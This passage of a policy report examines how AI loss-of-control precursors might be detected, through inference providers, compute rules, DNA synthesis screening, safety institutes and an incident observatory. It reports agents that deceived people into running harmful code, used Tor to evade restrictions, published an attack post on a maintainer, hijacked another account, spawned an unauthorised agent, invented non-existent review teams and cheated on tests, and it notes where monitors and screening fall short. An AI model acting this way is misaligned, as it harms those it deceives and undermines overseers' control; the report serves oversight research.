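The inference provider can see much more. It can usually read prompts, because it has to decrypt them before an ordinary model can answer. It can compare a prompt with the account's earlier activity and, if it keeps logs, review weeks of reasoning. However, some providers let business customers turn off logging altogether and have any remaining records deleted. When clients use a model through a reseller or software vendor, the provider may know only that company's account, which may cover hundreds of clients. The provider could then have the full text of an agent's reasoning without knowing which client the agent belongs to.

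The July breach tested the argument under nearly ideal conditions. All the agents' reasoning went through OpenAI, with no customer confidentiality to protect and no reseller in between. OpenAI was still slow to recognise its own agents. It says that certain monitors would have caught them in time, and those monitors read the agents' reasoning. This supports the narrower claim that inference providers are probably the best place to look for an agent that depends on a hosted model, provided that they read what it writes and don't just count its requests.

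### Models on private machines

Providers can't monitor an agent that never contacts them. The people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were mostly unworried by this possibility. One software engineer said that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push advanced AI further into the cloud.

That judgement already looks too optimistic. In June 2026, the month the study came out, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to another. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call this more concerning than OpenAI's test. It was a research demonstration, but a worm of this kind would leave no prompts, bills or account details with any inference provider.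 Hugging Face used a downloaded model to analyse the July attack, which is further evidence that such models can do serious security work.

Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The paper cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the lag is still similar, anything a hosted model can do today will soon be possible where providers can't see it. Safeguards also hold up poorly after publication. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of modified models, downloaded 43.1 million times in total, in which the modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

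The largest open models still need more chips than most people own, so many users will rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider can examine the customer's account, bill and some traffic, but the customer runs the model and keeps the prompts.

### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies selling large amounts of computing power should have to identify their customers, as banks do. Providers would keep records on customers above a threshold of computing power and report high-risk ones to the US government, which would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. The scheme was meant to identify developers of frontier models without burdening other customers. An agent that uses an existing model needs far less computing power than training a model does, so it would probably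 stay below the threshold.

The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 was broader. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The draft's definition of a dangerous model mentioned evading human control through deception, but the rule would have required a report only when a foreign customer trained such a model, not when a model evaded control.

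In the draft, the department asked whether providers should have to report "red flags", meaning patterns or activities that suggest a possible cyberattack. Such a rule could have revealed some early signs of an AI threat by cyberattack, whether or not the provider knew that an AI was responsible.

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers seems not to have moved past the proposal stage. Its section on AI training relied on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025.

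Know-your-customer checks have since returned as part of export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. A January licensing rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires foreign buyers of certain chips to screen their own customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote use. By February the government was attaching many such conditions case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026).

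The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for a new law. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

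The threshold in the November rule equals the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, while a frontier model can run on 8 to 16. The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's aim as stopping customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule would not cover an AI agent that rented a few machines with an American company's account, whatever the agent was doing.

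### Whether providers must report

None of these rules requires a cloud or inference provider to report signs that an AI is acting on its own. The incident laws of California, New York and Illinois and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act place duties on developers. A company such as Google, which both develops models and rents out machines, has duties for its own models but not for a customer's agent that runs on another developer's model. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover every company involved in deploying a model, because the developer of an open model often cannot observe what goes wrong with it.

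Volunteering the information is difficult too. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office says American companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government (*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). A bill introduced on 26 June would let cloud companies report customers to the Commerce Department for suspected misuse, but only customers associated with American adversaries. Its co-sponsor John Moolenaar said it would also require companies to verify their users' identities, but the office's summary mentions only voluntary reporting.

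### Privacy, cost and usefulness

ITIF's main objection to identity checks is that the people they are meant to catch will lie. Criminals can use stolen identities, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that have already passed a check. An AI agent could do the same. In an experiment that Bollinger and colleagues describe, an agent publishing a phone app invented a telephone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs. Collecting a telephone number would not have stopped the agent, but calling the number might have. A proper check would force an agent to steal an identity or recruit a person, and either step would give another chance to catch it.

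The privacy objection is that copies of passports and company documents would attract hackers. ITIF adds that a provider can't tell foreign customers from American ones without checking everybody, and that European governments would object to American companies passing on their citizens' data. The Commerce Department had tried to limit the intrusion. It didn't ask for national identity numbers, let companies choose how to verify customers, and offered exemptions to those with good anti-abuse programmes. It also believed many providers already collected most of the information.

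The department estimated that verifying and recording each customer would take 20 minutes, and that setting up the system would take the industry about 245,000 hours. Setup comes to 274 hours for each of some 900 companies, or about seven weeks of one employee's time, and each company would then spend 91 hours a year. The four large providers that dominate the market could easily handle this work, but a small reseller might struggle. ITIF was more worried that foreign customers would leave for non-American providers, and an estimate of working hours doesn't include that lost business.

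ITIF's objections to suspicious activity reports are more persuasive. Banks can write useful reports because they see the transactions, whereas a company renting out machines generally cannot see what its customers are doing. Suspicious activity would also be hard to define, and ITIF doubted that any agency had the staff and expertise to deal with the reports. An inference provider could describe an agent's behaviour much better, but only if its staff or another AI model read customers' private work.

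## DNA synthesis screening and the weapons route

A company that makes DNA has to read a sequence before it can build it, so it sees more of its customers' work than companies that rent out computers, which mostly can't see what customers do with them. DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of units called nucleotides whose order carries genetic instructions. A customer sends the sequence as text, and the supplier posts back the molecule. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step, where a digital design becomes physical material, as the main chance to stop misuse. It is also where the weapons route is most likely to leave a record.

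Concern about orders for synthetic DNA predates today's AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and within a few years private groups had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use. The American government first published guidance, also voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

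### From order to delivery

Screening starts with software that compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under a US framework published in 2024, suppliers were to check every window of 200 nucleotides and could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They could also set aside matches that posed no known risk, which saves a lot of work because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives.

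After a match, the supplier tries to confirm that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a legitimate use for the material. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends verifying everyone who receives a matching sequence, including the end user, and recording each transfer of the material.

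A reviewer then has to consider the match and the customer together. A vaccine laboratory at a well-known university may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while the same order from a month-old company at a residential address would need an explanation. The reviewer can ask the customer for more information before deciding whether to fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

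If a DNA supplier refuses an order but doesn't report it, the refusal gives almost no early warning, because other suppliers don't know about the attempt. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that suppliers have tended to draw up their lists of sequences to flag independently, so a customer refused by one company can hope that another will not flag the sequence.

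### IGSC, IBBIS and SecureDNA

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is an association of suppliers that promise to follow a common protocol on how close a match must be to count, when staff should escalate it and which records to keep. One aim was to stop customers from shopping around for a lax supplier. American companies lead the consortium, but Mehta and Hopkins note that large Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, also take part.

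The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, works on standards and offers screening software, the Common Mechanism, meant to help suppliers without their own biosecurity experts. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs screening as a free online service. It encrypts each order before comparing it with the list of sequences it is looking for, so the supplier doesn't have to reveal a customer's design and SecureDNA doesn't have to reveal the list.

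None of the three appears to keep a shared register of refused orders or suspicious customers. The IGSC's protocol gets its members to screen orders in the same way, but apparently not to tell each other whom they have turned away. A supplier can run the Common Mechanism on its own computers without telling IBBIS the result. SecureDNA's encryption protects trade secrets, but it presumably also makes it harder to notice related orders placed with two companies.

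Legally protected channels for sharing anonymised data on rejected sequences are still only a proposal. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, recommends them and describes screening across several orders at once as being at an early stage. The biotechnology industry's information-sharing centre, Bio-ISAC, which is mentioned in EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), deals mainly with cyber threats. Legal barriers discourage companies from pooling customer data, and Mehta and Hopkins add that mistrust between the United States and China can delay warnings about suspicious customers across borders.

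Many suppliers may not screen at all, and so would have nothing to pool. IBBIS has mapped more than 700 suppliers worldwide and found public evidence of a screening process at only 69. That figure probably overstates the problem, because some companies screen without advertising it and the large ones that do screen fill a disproportionate share of orders. Still, it is far below the target in Sentinel Bio's plan, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

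### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening to replace the 2024 framework. President Trump had asked in May 2025 for a replacement within 90 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days after his request, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House to ask whether a replacement existed.

Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, including through another organisation's grant, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish the list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. To be listed, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a verified screener, check who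 its customers are, report flagged orders, and keep its screening records and exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

NIST, the federal standards institute, will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, verify the screeners, and test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes these duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could qualify by stating publicly that it complied (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* lists the conditions).

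The reporting rules matter most for spotting early signs. The old framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Now screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures. Because one screener can serve many suppliers, it could see attempts at different companies without the companies exchanging customers' names. This would partly make up for the missing register if someone at the FBI compares the reports, though it can't help with orders that no screener flags.

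The screening policy requires a report based on an order alone, before the customer has received anything, and officials don't have to prove that the customer meant harm. Most of the AI incident rules in California and the EU, by contrast, require a report only after harm has occurred. No current American rule comes much closer to compulsory reporting of a precursor to harm.

The rules are stricter than before for benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, and limited offline use will be allowed under conditions that NIST has checked.

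The requirements are phased in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. The 2024 framework had planned to cut its screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, so the long wait for a replacement has caused a delay of about a year. The penalties are heavier than before. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

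### What the policy leaves out

Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can buy from any supplier. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the policy covers most of the research. It is less effective as a filter for dangerous customers, because scientists with federal grants have already been through an application and work at institutions with biosafety staff. A person recruited by an AI system, or a small company set up to place one order, would probably have no federal grant, so the policy would not restrict where they buy.

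The policy reaches these buyers only if suppliers choose to screen everybody. Many might, since one process is easier to run than two. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped found SecureDNA, hopes they will, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and by skipping it can offer lower prices and faster delivery than a competitor that screens.

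Esvelt also finds some of the policy's key terms vague and is uneasy that nobody has to screen anything shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require it, so many old machines will stay in use without the new controls. She adds that ordering DNA isn't the only way to get a dangerous pathogen. Other checks on biological material are patchy. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) explains that American border agents can seize a suspect sample but lack standard protocols for identifying it.

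Funding may be the most immediate problem. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and without verified screeners there can be no Adherent Suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. A later president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump withdrew the order behind the 2024 framework.

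Congress could fix several of these problems. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, along with audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and to give NIST legal authority to test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress. The present Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

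The bills have unusual supporters. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies risk little by supporting rules for another industry. The manufacturers' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening, although Mehta and Hopkins caution that large suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller competitors.

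A law covering all American customers would also bind foreign suppliers that sell to them. The United States accounts for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy applies to a smaller group of buyers, so its reach must be smaller.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act is closer to the Senate bill than to the November policy. It would also require suppliers to report suspicious transactions and benchtop machines to have built-in screening. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance that covers sequences, customers, escalation and benchtop machines.

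| Measure | Whom it covers | How it is enforced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | NIST testing, loss of funding | In stages until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to American customers | Audits and adversarial testing | Introduced January 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | National audits, fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
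| UK screening guidance | Suppliers and users | None, compliance is voluntary | Published October 2024 |

### How well screening works

In 2006 a buyer tested screening by ordering a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier, which sold it without vetting the order properly. The purchase helped persuade the industry to organise. In a later test, researchers posing as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of the suppliers shipped the order.

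Membership of the IGSC made almost no difference. Twelve of its 13 members in the test filled the order, compared with 24 of the 25 other suppliers. This test is the most informative because it covered the whole process, including the customer check, which should have been the easiest part to get right. But it came before the November policy, and a supplier that knows NIST may be placing the next fake order has more reason to be careful.

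Other researchers have tested the software alone. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the redesigned versions because they largely checked for resemblance to known threats. After software updates, they flagged on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers judged by computer which designs were likely to work and didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

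*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then tested four recently updated programs on a harder task, detecting redesigned sequences that had been cut into short fragments. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two did better after an upgrade. Horvitz thinks the results confirm that the tools are effective, but also sees an urgent need for new approaches. Zakaria and colleagues emphasise the variation between tools and regard short fragments as a significant remaining challenge.

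Both readings fit the data, and the variation is a good argument for NIST's new role. When suppliers could pick any program, a customer's chance of being caught depended partly on which one the supplier had bought. A NIST test that every screener must pass would at least set a minimum, if NIST keeps it up to date. Sentinel Bio aims for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030.

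### What an order reveals about AI

AI was one reason the American government took up screening in earnest. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out of President Biden's executive order on AI and presents screening as a way to manage AI's risks in biology. But sellers can't tell from a DNA order whether an AI system was behind the purchase, only who the buyer is.

Software that recognises a toxin gene will flag it whether the order comes from a terrorist, a careless student or an AI agent, so who or what is behind an order hardly matters for stopping an attack. It does matter a good deal for early warning. Police who receive a report of a refused order will naturally look for a human culprit. If they find one, they may well close the case, and an AI that had recruited this person could try somebody else.

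As with cloud accounts, a proper customer check is more likely to stop an invented identity than a real person willing to place the order, especially one who works at a legitimate laboratory. Automated laboratories make checking harder because they can order material for clients. The supplier's customer is then the laboratory, and the supplier doesn't learn who or what requested the experiment unless it asks about the end user, as the HHS guidance recommends.

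Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept, puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that could read the mark would know that a particular kind of tool had produced the design. But many legitimate scientists now design proteins with AI, so the mark would be little evidence of intent and no evidence of who decided to place the order. Designs from tools without the feature would carry no mark.

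Correspondence with customers is more promising. Suppliers on the federal list will have to keep it for eight years, so investigators could search it for the same phrasing or cover story in orders from apparently unconnected people. The AI conversation that led to an order would be even better evidence, and it would be on the buyer's phone or computer. An investigator who found it could ask the AI's developer to check its logs, since developers run their own searches for misuse. None of this needs new technology, but somebody has to think of asking about AI, and the published accounts of the November policy don't mention any question about it.

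Another American policy addresses AI more directly. In July 2026 the White House issued rules on high-risk life-science research that call for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that they would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. That should reveal some risky projects, but a secret buyer is unlikely to describe the work to a funder.

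### Chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons

Biological weapons are covered by an international treaty but have no inspectorate, which is one reason so much depends on suppliers and on national controls like those examined in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian and Berman, 2026). Chemical and nuclear weapons have both treaties and inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants that its member states declare, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material in civilian use is where governments say it is. No comparable body inspects conventional weapons, so governments rely mainly on export licences, and groups of supplier countries coordinate the lists of goods that need one. All these systems track materials, sites, buyers and stated uses, and none appears to check routinely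 whether an AI system is behind a purchase. Nuclear inspectors may not need to, because missing uranium is alarming whoever took it. Conventional weapons are harder, because an AI that took control of armed drones already in service would not have to buy or ship anything, and the first sign would be in a military network's logs.

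## AI safety institutes and the Loss of Control Observatory

Weapons inspectors and DNA suppliers have little reason to ask whether an AI system is behind a purchase, but the staff of an AI safety institute would think to ask, because their job is to study what advanced AI can do. However, nearly everything they know comes from tests they run themselves. Neither the British nor the American institute appears to receive records regularly from AI systems in ordinary use. For evidence of ordinary use, the British institute relies on a small project it funds, which collects users' complaints from social media.

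### The British and American institutes

AISI, the British institute, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, has had three names since 2024: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as the main work in this field.

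| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing models, research on safeguards and control, advice to governments | Testing models, guidelines and standards |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million, judging by the American figure | $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Test results | Published regularly, most recently in October 2026 | Publication had stopped by August 2026 |

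The American figures come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, which puts the US centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. It has kept issuing guidance, including its share of October's advice on control incidents, so it seems to have stopped publishing only test results.

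CAISSI's place in the government is also changing. In early October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. The force is supposed to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will win the centre more attention and money. The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep the promises they made in September's voluntary accord. CAISSI would be an obvious candidate for the job, but it would first need the money to grow several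 times larger.

Neither institute appears able to force a developer to hand over a model or its logs. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and the American arrangement depends on promises companies made under President Biden. The EU's AI Office can demand access. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could in principle stop cooperating, but AISI has still publicly named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when they misbehaved.

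AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026. Most describe tests of what models can do, such as attacking a simulated network or rebuilding a biological design tool from a published paper. Two come closer to monitoring. For one, researchers analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what people use agents for. This gives a useful picture of the market but can't identify an individual agent that is misbehaving. For the other, AISI staff tried to evade the monitors that developers run inside their own companies. This gave them some evidence of how well the monitors work, but not of what triggers them in practice.

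Tests give some warning. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model shows a worrying new skill in January, officials can expect anyone to be able to download a model with a similar skill by the summer, though they still won't know whether anyone has.

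### What AISI learned from its own incident

The July tests, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, are the closest AISI has come to observing a precursor as it happened. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The one-in-five figure is a poor guide to the general rate, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

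Besides pressing the maintainer to approve its code, the agent sent messages and files to other people to get them or their AI coding tools to run something harmful. AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in a sealed environment. AISI admits that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding, and that it was stopped by someone's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

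The agent set off AISI's security alarm by using Tor, an anonymity network, to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff went through all 122 runs only after that alarm, scanning the transcripts by machine and reading the important ones themselves. AISI is now auditing older tests for similar behaviour, so it evidently isn't sure that July was the first time.

AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Staff had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and AISI concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions made things worse in some runs by wrongly leading the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the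 agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. It also plans an outside review by METR. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the AISI incident and two others from the summer at level 2 on the institute's 0-to-5 warning scale.

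AISI wrote in its account of the incident that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is true if "similar" means fake identities and malicious code. But a project that AISI funds had already recorded an agent in ordinary use pressuring a volunteer who refused its code.

### How the Observatory finds its incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. The Observatory relies on people who use AI at work, who often post screenshots when a model does something alarming. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for such posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned if it might be a precursor.

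The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A first language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour for which a mundane explanation was less plausible. About one in 200 posts, 895 in total, scored 5 or higher. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

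The highest-scoring case, rated 8, began when an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer in charge, turned it down. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

Most of the other incidents were smaller, and about three quarters scored exactly 5. One agent that lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. Another, which had permission only to plan, reportedly started a second agent that could make changes. For months, Grok told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. The damage was usually limited or easy to undo, though one user lost everything on a drive, including years of photographs.

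Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic, but they did find several behaviours that researchers had previously seen mainly in experiments. This counters the objection that AI systems scheme only in tests designed to provoke it. Gaining extra permissions and starting unauthorised agents are plausible precursors on the cyber-led route. None of their published examples falls on the weapons-led route, which isn't surprising because most agents work with code and files.

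### Is the problem growing?

The growth in incidents attracted more attention than the incidents themselves.

| What the researchers counted on X | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

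Incidents grew almost three times as fast as posts about scheming, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If people had only started to talk more about scheming, the two should have grown at about the same rate. The models' behaviour may have changed, but the researchers also suggest that people may have been using more agents or had become better at posting convincing evidence.

The first of these is the bigger problem, because the Observatory has no count of how much work agents did. If they did five times as much in early March as in October, the rate of incidents per task did not rise. Several of the published examples involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people give broad access to their inboxes and accounts. More use of this kind will produce more accidents even if no agent behaves any worse. The raw number of incidents still matters to somebody worried about total harm,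 but it can't show whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

The scoring also calls for some caution. Two experts checked it by scoring 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. That is good agreement, but the researchers had picked the model out of nine for its performance on those same posts. Also, 52 chosen examples are a weak test of how often the model makes mistakes when only one post in 200 qualifies. If it wrongly passed one post in every 400, errors would make up about half of the 895. Screenshots can also be faked, so the researchers told the model to mark down jokes, memes and promotions, and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

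More recent counts don't show a steady trend. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The newspaper's other story that day, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), describes this as a peak, yet the researchers had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. Either the number fell a long way in the spring before it recovered, or the project changed how it counts. Either would be a good reason not to extrapolate in a straight line from October 2025. The latest total, from Eastern Eye (2026), is more than 1,600 incidents recorded in 2026.

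### People who don't know they have something to report

The Observatory believes its figures are too low, because it counts an incident only if somebody notices it, thinks it important and describes it publicly on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect to find more incidents on Reddit and other sites. Most people who reported incidents on X in 2026 were software developers. Nurses, clerks and civil servants also use AI at work, but they are less likely to post screenshots, and their employers may forbid them to.

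A wider search would not solve the problem with the persuasion-led route. A deleted database is easy to notice, but someone whom an agent has manipulated generally thinks the decision was their own. They have no complaint to make and may even post a recommendation of the product. Such a post would probably fail the Observatory's first search, which looks for words of suspicion or alarm. The cases of deception in the collection are therefore mostly ones that failed or that somebody later saw through.

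This also makes a falling count ambiguous. It could mean that models had become more honest, or that they had become better at lying.

Other people sometimes notice what the user doesn't. Shambaugh, who wrote about the matplotlib agent, was its target, not its owner. Family members, colleagues and moderators could also report what they notice, but they would rarely have a transcript, and the Observatory's method centers on transcripts.

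### Databases built from the news

Older collections of AI incidents rely mainly on journalists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles and groups those about the same event. The monitor listed about 18,000 incidents and hazards in the autumn of 2026. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public. It added 148 incidents from May to July (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), while the Observatory logged twice as many in July alone. A third project, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into categories, so it adds no new reports.

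Shaffer Shane and colleagues object that reporters prefer stories with a victim or a large loss, so this approach will miss an agent that quietly gives itself extra permissions. They also object that a report can take days, weeks or months to reach a database, which is too slow for an emergency. Definitions of an incident also differ. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred.

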